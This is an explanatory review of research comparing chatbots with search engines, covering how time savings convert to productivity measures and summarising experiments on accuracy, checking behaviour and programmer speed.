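# Productivity gains from chatbots compared with search engines, and why time savings may not add up to higher output

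## What counts as a productivity gain, and compared with what

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in written conversation, using a large language model, which is software trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. A conventional search engine, such as Google for most of its history, returns a ranked list of links and leaves the user to read and combine the sources. People use both to find information, at home and at work. Since 2022, economists and computer scientists have tried to measure whether chatbots make that work faster, and whether the time saved raises the output of companies and countries.

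*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review by Alex Imas with studies up to March 2026, lists many experiments in which people with AI finished particular tasks faster or better. In national statistics, however, Imas saw only early signs of a gain. Some of that gap is real and needs explaining, but some arises because researchers measure different things, use different units and compare AI with different alternatives.

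### Looking something up, two ways

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) built an experiment around choices like the following. Someone who runs a delivery service wants a car with plenty of cargo space that is still short enough to park, and is choosing between a Jeep Wrangler and a Hyundai Santa Fe. The better car is the one with more cargo space for its length.

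With a search engine, people tend to look up one car and one dimension at a time. The buyer types a few words about the Jeep's cargo space, scans the links and short extracts, opens one or two, finds the figure and writes it down. The buyer then does the same for the Jeep's length and for both Santa Fe figures. After these four lookups, the buyer still has to divide one figure by the other for each car and compare the results.

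With a chatbot, the buyer types the whole question and reads an answer that already picks out the figures and does the division. Following up is also easier. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (Orchard and Lodoen, 2026) gives the example of a headache. A Google user who wants something more specific changes the query and gets another list of results, while a chatbot user adds that it feels like a tension headache and gets a narrower answer.

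The chatbot user's remaining task is to check the answer, which may well need it. The tool that Spatharioti and colleagues built tended to get one car, the Toyota 4Runner, wrong because it confused the figures for cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down. Search results offer some protection against this sort of mistake, since the user can see who published each figure and whether the sources disagree. A chatbot's answer offers fewer of these cues, and its links, if it has any, are often in small footnotes.

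People also check facts less often when they use a chatbot than when they use a search engine. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition with ChatGPT or Google over eight days and keep diaries. Google users described checking a fact against another source in 19% of their entries, ChatGPT users in 3%. Only 35 people finished the study, so these figures are rough. Part of the time a chatbot saves is time the user would otherwise have spent checking, and whether that counts as a gain depends on whether the answer was right.

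### Three measures

The simplest measure is the *time saving*, which is how much less time the same task takes, as a percentage of the original time. If a task took 10 minutes and now takes 6, the time saving is 40%.

*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital includes equipment, buildings and software. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, illustrates the difference with three companies that dig trenches. Alice's company digs a mile of trench a day with ten people working by hand. Bob's company digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so its labour productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so the two companies have the same TFP. Carlos's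 company also has two people and an excavator, but digs a mile and a half. Its TFP is 50% higher than Bob's, perhaps because Carlos schedules work or trains his people better.

AI can be an excavator in this sense. If a company gets more work out of each hour by spending heavily on software and computers, its labour productivity rises by the full amount and its TFP by less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook sets out the arithmetic, which for a whole economy is approximately:

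TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of costs × growth in capital) − (labour's share of costs × growth in labour)

Suppose output and capital both grow by 3%, hours and workforce skills stay the same, and capital accounts for a third of costs. Labour productivity then grows by 3%, but total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 2%, because the extra capital explains the other percentage point.

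Whether a time saving raises measured productivity depends partly on what statisticians count as hours and output. The Bureau's hours worked include coffee breaks. If a worker finishes a report half an hour early and spends the half hour chatting, she has saved time, but output and hours are unchanged, so labour productivity has not moved. Economists call paid time not spent working *on-the-job leisure*. The OECD's *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels* treats hours actually worked, paid or unpaid, as the right measure of labour. By that standard, someone who stops answering email unpaid in the evening and still gets as much done has become more productive, even if the payroll shows the same contracted hours.

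The main productivity figures leave out some gains. The Bureau's headline measures exclude general government because statisticians estimate government output mostly from what governments pay their staff, and this method shows little or no productivity growth whatever the staff achieve. A tax office that answers letters twice as fast therefore adds nothing to the headline number. A family that plans its holiday in one evening instead of three also adds nothing to it, but the family gains *consumer surplus*, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it.

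### From minutes saved to output per hour

A time saving and a rise in output per hour are two descriptions of the same change, but they are different numbers. If a task takes *t* hours, a worker completes 1/*t* of them per hour. Cut the time by a share *s* and the task takes (1 − *s*)*t* hours, so the worker completes 1/((1 − *s*)*t*) per hour. Divide the new rate by the old one and subtract 1, and the rise in output per hour is

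*s* / (1 − *s*)

For the task that fell from 10 minutes to 6, *s* is 0.4, so output per hour rises by 0.4/0.6, or 67%. The worker used to finish six an hour and now finishes ten. The two percentages are close for small savings (5% less time means 5.3% more output per hour) but differ widely for large ones. Halving the time doubles output per hour, and cutting it by 80% multiplies output per hour by five, a rise of 400%. Conversely, a rise of *g* in output per hour corresponds to a time saving of *g*/(1 + *g*).

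Time savings and gains in output per hour have to be converted to the same measure before studies can be compared. Imas's list includes an experiment in which programmers with an AI coding tool finished a task "55.8 percent faster", and a study of customer-support staff who resolved 14 to 15% more issues per hour. The programmers' figure is a cut in time, equivalent to an increase of about 126% in output per hour. The support staff's gain, taken as 15%, is equivalent to a time saving of about 13%. The gap between the two results is much wider than it appears from the published percentages.

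Converting time saved into output per hour assumes that the finished work is as good as before. Suppose that, in the task that fell from 10 minutes to 6, one answer in five is wrong, and the user notices and redoes the task the old way in 10 minutes. The average time is then 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 8 minutes, so the saving drops from 40% to 20%, and the rise in output per hour from 67% to 25%. If the user doesn't notice, the measured saving is still 40%, but someone else has to deal with the error later. *Frontier Radar #2*, a review of the evidence by the news site The Decoder, calls this the difference between gross and net gains, and gives the example of a tool that saves five minutes of writing but causes ten minutes of review. If the chatbot instead improves the work, the time saved understates the gain.

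### The comparator

Time savings are measured against a *comparator*, which is what the people without the chatbot use: nothing, their usual tools, or a search engine. In a hypothetical case, an employee at a housing charity has to write half a page on how eviction notice periods differ between two countries. With a chatbot, this takes 12 minutes, including checking.

| What the employee would use instead | Time without the chatbot | Time saving | Rise in output per hour |
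|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the law books on the shelf | 60 minutes | 80% | 400% |
| Usual tools: old memos, a colleague, some searching | 24 minutes | 50% | 100% |
| A good search engine, used well | 15 minutes | 20% | 25% |

The chatbot is the same in every row, yet one honest researcher could report that it makes people five times as productive and another that it makes them 25% more productive.

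The right comparison depends on the question. Comparing work done with a chatbot to work done without help shows how much of the work the chatbot can take over. It is a poor guide to what a country stands to gain, because office workers already had search engines, and whatever those did for output is already in the statistics. Estimating that gain requires a comparison with usual practice. Someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine needs a direct comparison of the two.

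For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run these trials in the summer of 2025. The interviewees described control groups that had basic internet search, other software, or human experts to ask. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants, so the measured benefit is "always relative to something". A partial remedy is to require reports to name the comparator, which a claim like "ChatGPT saves 50%" leaves out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for reporting a result that includes the people, the task, their AI access, the size of the change, the comparator, and the period.

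The baseline for comparison is also changing. For many queries, search engines now show *AI summaries* above the links. These are answers written by a language model, such as Google's AI Overviews. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, distinguish this kind of AI from standalone chatbots, which people have to visit separately. The distinction is sensible, but search with AI summaries is still a different baseline from search without them. If an AI summary cuts the charity employee's search from 15 minutes to 13, the chatbot's advantage falls from 20% to about 8%, even though the chatbot still takes 12 minutes.

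Search engines now include AI, so experimenters have to work to keep them separate from chatbots. Mittal and colleagues had their Google users add "-ai" to every query, which removes the AI summary, and checked screenshots to confirm that they had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, warns that AI inside search engines makes an internet-only control group less "clean", and suggests keeping that group away from certain search engines. Both measures make the experiment cleaner, but they compare chatbots with a form of search that fewer and fewer people use.

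It is also hard to find people who will work without AI. The post *Cyborg evals* reports that when the research organisation METR studied software developers, 30% to 50% of them held back some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI.

### Task, worker, company, economy

Researchers measure gains at four levels, and a gain at one level may not lead to a gain at the next. A *task* is a single piece of work, such as the half page on eviction. A *worker* does many tasks, so saving 40% of the time on a task that takes up a tenth of the week frees 4% of the week. A *company* gains when it sells more or spends less, and a draft that is ready on Monday doesn't help if the only person who can approve it is away until Thursday. The approval is then a *bottleneck*, a step that AI does not speed up and that limits the speed of the whole process. The *economy* is the sum of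 all companies, with transfers between them cancelled out. If two estate agents both use AI to win clients from each other, each can gain some clients while the total number of houses sold stays the same.

| Kind of study | Level | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments that assign a chatbot or a search engine | Task | Whether the tool changes speed and accuracy on set questions | What people do with the spare minutes |
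| Workplace trials | Task and worker | What access to AI does to real work over weeks or months | The gain over search alone, since the comparison group keeps all its usual tools |
| Browsing records | Worker, or person at home | What people do when nobody instructs them | Whether the answers were right |
| Surveys | Worker and company | Who uses AI, and how much time they think it saves | How much time it does save |
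| Payroll records | Worker and company | Changes in pay, hours and jobs | Output |
| Economic models and national statistics | Economy | The possible size of the total, and whether productivity is rising | How much of a rise is due to AI |

The experiments and many of the workplace trials are *randomised*, meaning that chance decides who gets which tool, so a difference in results comes from the tool and not from the sort of person who likes it. The other kinds of study mostly lack this advantage. In a survey or a browsing record, the people who use chatbots most may have been quicker workers to begin with.

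Most published experiments tested models older than those of late 2026. The tool that Spatharioti and colleagues built, for example, ran on GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, and could not hold a conversation. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluate language models. Among those from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor was out. Few of these publications are productivity trials, but such trials are unlikely to be quicker, since they have to recruit people and watch them work. They are also expensive to repeat because each new model requires a new group of participants, as one researcher told Paskov and colleagues.

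The older trials probably understate how much chatbots now improve productivity compared with no help at all. It is much less certain that they understate the gain over a search engine, because search engines have been adding language models too.

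## Experiments that assign people a chatbot or a search engine

The most direct way to measure what a chatbot adds to search is to randomly assign people a chatbot or a search engine and give everyone the same questions. Researchers ran two such experiments in 2023 with GPT-3.5. People with the AI tool took about 40% less time in one and about 50% less in the other, and their answers were roughly as good when the tool's information was correct. Several later experiments used much better models, but none found a saving that large. One found a saving of 17%, and in two others people with a chatbot took longer than people without one. The tasks also changed, which probably explains more of the difference than the change in models.

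Participants in all these experiments worked on tasks that researchers had set, whereas a field experiment on Google's AI Overviews studied people's own searches.

### The first results

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) give the full results of the car-buying experiment in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They ran it in spring 2023 with 90 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. They randomly assigned 51 people to use a tool built on GPT-3.5 and 39 to use a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. Each person made five choices between two SUVs.

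People took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice with the AI tool and 3.4 minutes with the search engine, a saving of a little over half. The AI group sent fewer queries per choice (1.9 against 2.5) but included more in each one. A score counting the cars, measurements and sums in each query, capped at five, averaged 3.4 for the AI group and 1.8 for the search group. The time gap could easily have been wider if many people in the search group had not found web pages that already compared the cars, which spared them four separate lookups.

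The other early experiment, *ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023), covered a wider range of tasks. In it, 95 Americans used either a conversational replica of ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 or a replica of Google Search to do three tasks: find the name of the first woman in space and her age at the time, list five websites for booking a flight from Phoenix to Cincinnati, and check three statements from a news article about a climate summit. Participants timed themselves, and the researchers marked each task out of 10.

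| Task | Minutes, chatbot | Minutes, search | Time saving | Score, chatbot | Score, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman in space | 1.8 | 3.4 | 46% | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| Flight-booking links | 2.4 | 3.6 | 34% | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Checking three statements | 7.1 | 11.8 | 40% | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| All three | 11.4 | 18.8 | 39% | 8.6 | 8.8 |

The server logs show an even larger saving, 5.8 minutes with the chatbot against 15.0 with the search engine, but they overstate the difference. Timing for the chatbot group ended when the last answer arrived, so it left out the time people spent reading that answer. The self-reported times are the better measure.

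The chatbot group did best on the simplest question, which asked for an astronaut's name. Everyone in that group got full marks, while some people in the search group opened the right page but copied the wrong name because the article mentioned several.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed equally well overall, but this result depends on how they scored the flight links. Most of the chatbot group submitted the home pages of booking sites, while most of the search group submitted pages for the specific route. If only links to the right route count, the chatbot group scores 5.0 on that task and the search group 8.9, and their averages over all three tasks become 6.9 and 8.5. By this stricter standard, the chatbot group finished sooner partly because it did less of the work.

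### When the answer is wrong

On the first four car choices, where the AI tool was mostly reliable, the AI group chose correctly 95% of the time and the search group 92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the fifth, Spatharioti and colleagues picked a comparison they knew the tool tended to get wrong, involving the Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo figures the tool mixed up. The AI group's accuracy fell to 47%, while the search group's was 93%.

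Success on that question depended on what people typed. Thirty of the 51 people in the AI group asked once and accepted the answer. Of these, 23 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car, and the other seven chose correctly after getting a right answer. Most of the 23 had pasted in the researchers' question word for word, while the seven tended to put it in their own words. Another 11 people sent four or more queries, got accurate figures each time, and all chose correctly. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again about either car. They seem not to have noticed anything wrong, since the AI group rated its results just as reliable as the search group rated its own.

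Suppose people had the same error rates on every choice as on the 4Runner one and worked at their average speeds. Someone with the AI tool would make about 18 correct choices an hour and someone with the search engine about 16, so a productivity measure that counted only correct choices would favor the AI tool. But the person with the AI tool would also make about 20 wrong choices an hour, compared with one for the person with the search engine, and would not know which ones were wrong.

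The researchers deliberately included the 4Runner question to see how people handle a wrong answer, so the 47% figure doesn't measure how often AI tools are wrong. A chatbot that looks up figures on the web should make this mistake less often than GPT-3.5 did, but users who never check its answers will still miss its mistakes.

The fact-checking task in Xu and colleagues' experiment went wrong in a similar way. One statement said the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit ran from 7 to 15 December, when it ran until the 18th. The chatbot answered yes when the researchers pasted in the statement and asked whether it was true, but gave the right dates when they asked when the summit took place. Pasting in the statement was the natural approach, and 71% of the chatbot group marked the statement as true.

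On-screen warnings about less probable figures can help people choose correctly. Spatharioti and colleagues ran a second experiment with 120 people, all given an AI tool, this time built on GPT-3. They used this older model because it let them see the probability assigned to each number it wrote. For one group, the tool marked a figure in red if that probability was 50% or less. Another group also saw the more probable figures in green, and a third saw plain text. On the hard choice, 26% of people with plain text were correct, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. Most people with coloured figures sent at least one more query before deciding, which took them somewhat longer.

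However, the researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the hard pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake when asked a second time. The experiment is good evidence that people will check when something prompts them to, but weaker evidence that checking with the same chatbot is enough.

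### Newer chatbots, and both tools together

GPT-3.5 had no access to the web. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, Ross and Russell, 2025) reports a trial of a chatbot that did. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, were given either the free version of Microsoft Copilot or Google Search. They read short stories about people who needed health services in rural areas and completed eight tasks. One story was about a man who uses a wheelchair, struggles with English and can't afford the taxis he needs to look for work. Participants had to list the information needed to tell whether he qualifies for a payment called Mobility Allowance, and find a phone number he could call given his difficulty with English.

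Average accuracy across the eight tasks was about the same, at 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google, but the groups differed more on individual tasks. The Copilot group found an average of 4.7 of the six conditions for Mobility Allowance, against 3.4 for the Google group, and 84% of them named the right service for applying for aged care, against 58%. The Google group did somewhat better at finding a correct phone number for Hamid (79% against 64%) and the name and address of a nearby mental health centre (69% against 53%). Either of these last two gaps could be due to chance, but they are consistent with the results for the flight links, where people with a search engine were also better at finding one particular thing and people with a chatbot accepted something more general.

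If anything, the marking favoured Copilot, because Simmich and colleagues gave points for correct information without deducting any for wrong information, and the typical answer from the Copilot group was more than twice as long. But free Copilot was a weak tool even then. When the researchers tested several chatbots on the same questions in September 2024, all the paid ones did substantially better than the free ones. Copilot scored only 58% with the questions pasted in verbatim, so the participants may have improved on that by rephrasing them or opening the sources. By contrast, in an Oxford trial of medical self-assessment, chatbots did better alone than when people used them.

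Simmich and colleagues did not measure how long anyone took, so their trial cannot show whether Copilot saved time. The best recent evidence on time savings comes from Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*. In May and June 2026, they recruited 102 students at a vocational college in China and analyzed data from 96. A third had ChatGPT running GPT-5.3, a third had Bing, and a third had both in separate browser tabs. The Bing group provides an unusually clean comparison because the laboratory's version of Bing showed no AI summaries, which the researchers confirmed from screen recordings.

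The students had up to 20 minutes to solve a workplace problem about after-sales rules in online shopping that involved conflicting or missing information. They then had up to 10 minutes to solve a follow-up problem of the same type, using the same tools. The researchers told all three groups to check what they found.

| | Chatbot only | Bing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the two problems | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
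| Score on the first problem | 78.3 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| Score on the follow-up | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| Students who revised their answers | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Students who copied AI text directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |

Students took 17% less time with the chatbot than with Bing, which corresponds to about 20% more output per hour. The time saving was far smaller than in 2023, even though GPT-5.3 is much stronger than GPT-3.5. Part of the reason must be the time limit, since people with Bing used nearly all of their half hour and some might have gone on longer. The task was also harder than comparing two cars, because students had to weigh conflicting evidence and write an answer. A chatbot speeds up finding evidence more than weighing it, especially for people instructed to check.

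The reported times call for some caution. Students had at most 30 minutes, and Ma and colleagues report an average of 29.1 minutes for the Bing group with a standard deviation of 4.1. Those figures are possible only if one student finished in under ten minutes and nearly everyone else used the full time, which would be odd.

Students with both the chatbot and Bing scored higher than the chatbot-only group on both problems, and higher than the Bing-only group on the follow-up problem. The experiment found no clear difference between the chatbot-only and Bing-only groups on either problem. Eye tracking showed that students with only the chatbot spent 12% of their viewing time on evidence about sources, such as publishers' names, dates and links, compared with 28% for students with both tools.

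Two features of the design favour the students with both tools. The marks included points for the quality of sources, and the chatbot-only group could not open any websites. All the students also had instructions to check facts, which people at work mostly don't have. In the diaries that Mittal and colleagues collected, ChatGPT users hardly ever checked a fact elsewhere. The experiment shows that a chatbot and a search engine work well together when people use them as intended, but it doesn't show how often people would use them that way.

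Xu and colleagues added an earlier test of the combination to their paper in a December 2023 revision. People given both tools often picked the one that suited the task, but their results fell between those of the chatbot group and the search group. In contrast, the Chinese students with both tools did better on the follow-up problem than those with either one alone. The instruction to check may account for the difference.

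### Browsing without knowing what there is

The experiments so far gave people a definite question. But people often browse before they know what they want, and a chatbot can hinder this. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had 362 residents of New York and New Jersey search a catalogue of about 4,000 real events in New York City and pick the one they would most like to attend. One group had a filter menu like those on ticket sites, with drop-down lists for date and event type and a box that matched exact words. Another group had a chat window, and a third had both. The experiment therefore compares chat with a menu on an events site, not with a web search engine.

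To measure how much people liked their choice, Allu and Kagan asked them whether they would rather have a ticket or a sum of money, for a series of sums from $0 to $50. One participant in 20 then received what they had picked for a randomly chosen sum, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

| | Menu | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
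| Satisfaction with the event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

The chat group took 30% longer than the menu group and was less satisfied with what it found. (Allu and Kagan's headline figure of 26% more time compares chat with the other two groups combined.) Chat users valued their events less than people with both tools did, but the $3 gap between the chat and menu groups could be due to chance.

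Nearly all of the loss in value was among the 35% of participants who started with no particular event in mind. In this group, people with chat valued their choices about $16 less than people with the menu and $21 less than people with both. Among participants who had a specific event in mind, or at least some idea of one, the tool made no reliable difference to how much they valued their choices.

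Allu and Kagan offer two explanations for the chat group's poorer choices. The first is that a drop-down list shows what the catalogue contains, while a person facing an empty chat box has to guess. One participant asked for food events, which the catalogue did not have. The chat group explored an average of 1.1 of the three types of event, compared with 1.9 in the menu group. The second explanation is that writing queries and waiting for replies is tiring. Allu and Kagan estimate that this took up 37% of a chat session and 3% of a menu session, and people who spent more of their time this way were more likely to settle for one of the first ten events on the list. The experiment assigned the tools at random, so the tool caused the narrower searching and the extra typing. It is less certain that these caused the poorer choices, because people who explore more may be more motivated.

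The result was the same for three models, from the small GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4, which was new at the time. But this was a limited test of whether better models help, because a separate program picked the events that best matched each query and the model only wrote the accompanying reply. A better model could therefore change only how the events were described. A chatbot that first asked a few good questions, or opened with an overview of what was on, might well do better than this one.

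Adding chat to the drop-down menus did no harm but brought no clear benefit. Half of the people with both tools used only the menus, so for them the site was much the same as it would have been without chat.

### What people know afterwards

A chatbot may save less time overall if the user learns less and has to ask again later. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Melumad and Yun, whose online and laboratory studies had 10,462 participants in total. According to the summary in *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026), people gained shallower knowledge from chatbot summaries than from web search. Chatbot users then wrote shallower advice on the topic for others, and readers were less likely to follow it.

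Yu and Karatoprak Ersen predicted the same result for their own experiment and registered the prediction before collecting data. They gave 194 people either a chatbot running GPT-5 mini or a search engine and asked them to read up on a familiar controversy, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after reading. The results did not support the prediction. The chatbot group listed 2.8 new arguments on average and the search group 2.6, and the two groups explained their own positions equally well.

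The two results can both be right. Listing arguments about school uniforms takes less depth than writing useful advice, and most people have heard all of those arguments before. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also tested people right after they read an answer, when it was still fresh.

The chatbot group took longer than the search group, about eight minutes compared with five and a half. Participants could stop any time after one query, so these times reflect how long they chose to spend, not how long they needed. Chatbot users may have found the conversation more interesting, or the replies may just have been long. A tool that shortens tasks with a clear end may not shorten open-ended ones.

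In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested whether help with fact-checking makes people better at doing it themselves. Althea is an AI system that finds evidence about a claim. The experiment divided 961 participants into four groups. One used a version of Althea that gave a verdict with the evidence, and another used a version that guided them through the evidence and left the verdict to them. A third group searched on their own, and a fourth read unrelated news. Immediately afterwards, the Althea users had improved the most, by about one standard deviation more than the news readers. Ten days later, when tested without the system on claims they had not seen, the Althea users did no better than the news readers, while the people who had searched on their own still had a large advantage.

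Churina and colleagues added the self-search group in a later phase and did not randomly assign people between it and the other groups, so its members may have differed from the start. Otherwise, the self-search result would be strong evidence that doing the work teaches people something that watching an AI do it does not. The ten-day follow-up also includes only the people who returned for it, so the comparison would shift if more of the less motivated people dropped out of one group than another. The finding that Althea's benefit faded is better supported than the finding that self-search works, because people were randomly assigned to Althea or the news.

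This matters mainly for people who will face similar questions for years, such as the vocational students in China, and little for someone who needs a fact once. Ma and colleagues let the students keep their tools for the follow-up problem, so the higher scores of those with both a chatbot and a search engine do not show that they had learned more.

### Which tool for which task

The table below puts the timed comparisons together by the type of task. Health navigation is missing because nobody timed it.

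| Task | Source | Minutes: chatbot or AI tool | Minutes: search or menu | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact | Xu and colleagues | 1.8 | 3.4 | Chatbot |
| Compare two products | Spatharioti and colleagues | 1.6 | 3.4 | Equal when the AI is right, search when it is wrong |
| Find particular web pages | Xu and colleagues | 2.4 | 3.6 | Search |
| Check a statement | Xu and colleagues | 7.1 | 11.8 | Search |
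| Apply rules to a case | Ma and colleagues | 24.2 | 29.1 | Both together |
| Choose from an unfamiliar catalogue | Allu and Kagan | 3.6 | 2.8 | Menu, or both together |
| Read up on a controversy | Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | 8.0 | 5.5 | Equal |

A chatbot is the better tool when the user can state the question in a sentence and a mistake would do little harm or be easy to spot. A search engine is better for checking whether a claim is true and for finding a particular page or phone number. Someone who doesn't yet know the options is better off starting with a menu or a list. When the answer matters, using both a chatbot and a search engine is worthwhile.

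The rows from 2023 are the most likely to be out of date. A current chatbot with web access would probably find the right flight pages and the right dates for a climate summit, so search may have lost some or all of its advantage on those tasks. Nobody seems to have repeated these comparisons with a current model.

Using both tools added little time in two experiments. The students in China took 2.6 minutes (11%) longer with both tools than with the chatbot alone, but were still 2.3 minutes faster than with Bing alone. On the events site, using both took ten seconds longer than using the menu, a difference that could be due to chance. *Rethinking Search* (Sayeedi, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference for six pieces of university work in Bangladesh: an average of 30 minutes with both tools, 24 with Google and 19 with a GPT chatbot. But the researchers grouped students by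 their habits rather than at random. Eight of the twelve students switched freely between the tools, which leaves four people for all three averages.

A chatbot saves time overall as long as the share of its answers that the user checks is smaller than the share of time it saves per task. Suppose a task takes *t* minutes with a search engine and (1 − *s*)*t* with a chatbot, and the user checks a share *c* of the chatbot's answers by doing the whole search as well. The average time per task is then (1 − *s*)*t* + *ct*, which is less than *t* as long as *c* is smaller than *s*. The limit is about half of all answers at the speeds in the car experiment, and one in six at the speeds of the Chinese students.

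Checking a chatbot's answer usually takes less time than a full search, because the user only needs to confirm an answer they already have. The Chinese students with both tools finished sooner than those with Bing alone, even though they opened almost as many web pages (4.9 against 5.5).

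## Workplace experiments that compare AI with usual practice

Most of the productivity figures quoted for AI come from experiments that compare it with usual practice, which often includes searching the web. People with the AI tool can usually search as well, so these trials mostly measure what AI adds to search. Among the direct comparisons of chatbots and search engines, the experiment with Chinese vocational students has the most similar design. Students with both ChatGPT and Bing took 8% less time than those with Bing alone.

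The results vary widely. In 2022, freelance programmers with an AI tool wrote a small program in 56% less time than those without one. In early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they could use AI. The tools had improved greatly between the two experiments, so the difference must come mostly from the people and the tasks.

### The first trials

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from May and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers hired 95 programmers on the freelancing site Upwork to write a simple web server, a program that sends out web pages on request. Forty-five were assigned to use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web and use Stack Overflow, a site where programmers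 answer each other's questions. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. Because the groups were so small, the data are consistent with a time saving anywhere from 21% to 89%.

The task suited the tool because it was short, required no knowledge of an existing program, and came with twelve automatic tests that let the programmers check whether they were done. Faster programmers also earned more, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or for GitHub, the Microsoft company that sells Copilot.

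In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT in January and February 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. They asked 453 professionals, including managers, marketers and grant writers, to do two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half the participants signed up for ChatGPT and the other half for Overleaf, an editor for scientific documents, so that both groups had to sign up for something. Hardly anyone used Overleaf for the writing. The article mentions no ban on web search, but participants had little reason to search because Noy and Zhang avoided tasks that depended on precise facts.

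On the second task, the ChatGPT group took 17 minutes on average and the other group took 27, a saving of about 40%. Experienced professionals who did not know which group had written each text rated the ChatGPT group's texts 4.5 out of 7 and the other group's 3.8. The effect of using ChatGPT was probably larger than these differences, because a fifth of the people offered it chose not to use it and between 10% and 20% of the comparison group did use it.

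A third of the ChatGPT group handed in the chatbot's first text unchanged. About half did some editing, but they typically spent only a few minutes on it, and it did not improve their grades. So the experiment came close to comparing the chatbot's writing with people's. That is a fair test for generic writing, but not for writing that depends on knowing the company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT in their jobs said it was not useful there, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their own customers or products.

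Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on harder work with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of the consultants did 18 small tasks about developing and launching a new product. Compared with those without GPT-4, those who had it completed 12% more tasks, finished 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher. The study appeared as a working paper in 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, according to Harvard's D3 in *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

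Other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed so that the AI would get it wrong. Solving it meant combining figures from a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), reports that 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, one of which had also received a short introduction to writing prompts. Wrong answers were more than twice as common in the two GPT-4 groups combined as in the group without AI. The case shows that highly trained professionals also miss a chatbot's mistakes, but, like the Toyota 4Runner question, it does not measure how often AI is wrong. The summary says only that the comparison group had no AI, so it is unclear how much those consultants could look up.

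### Experienced programmers on their own projects

A stranger could finish the web server and press release tasks in one to three hours. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied how AI affects people who already know their work thoroughly. For METR, they recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, which are programs whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. They completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. Nearly every task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid the use of AI.

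When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. When AI was disallowed, they couldn't use chatbots or AI autocomplete but could still use search engines, including any AI running behind the scenes. This made the comparison demanding, because even without AI, the developers were experts working in familiar surroundings with a search engine.

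Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, which amounts to 16% less output per hour. The raw difference was 34%, but the 19% figure adjusts for the AI tasks being somewhat harder, judging by time estimates the developers gave before the coin toss. The result is uncertain enough that a slowdown of only 2% would also fit the data.

Becker and colleagues labelled what the developers were doing in 84 hours of screen recordings. With AI, developers spent smaller shares of their time on writing code and on searching and reading. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for answers and checked the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI replaced some searching, but the work it added took longer than the searching had.

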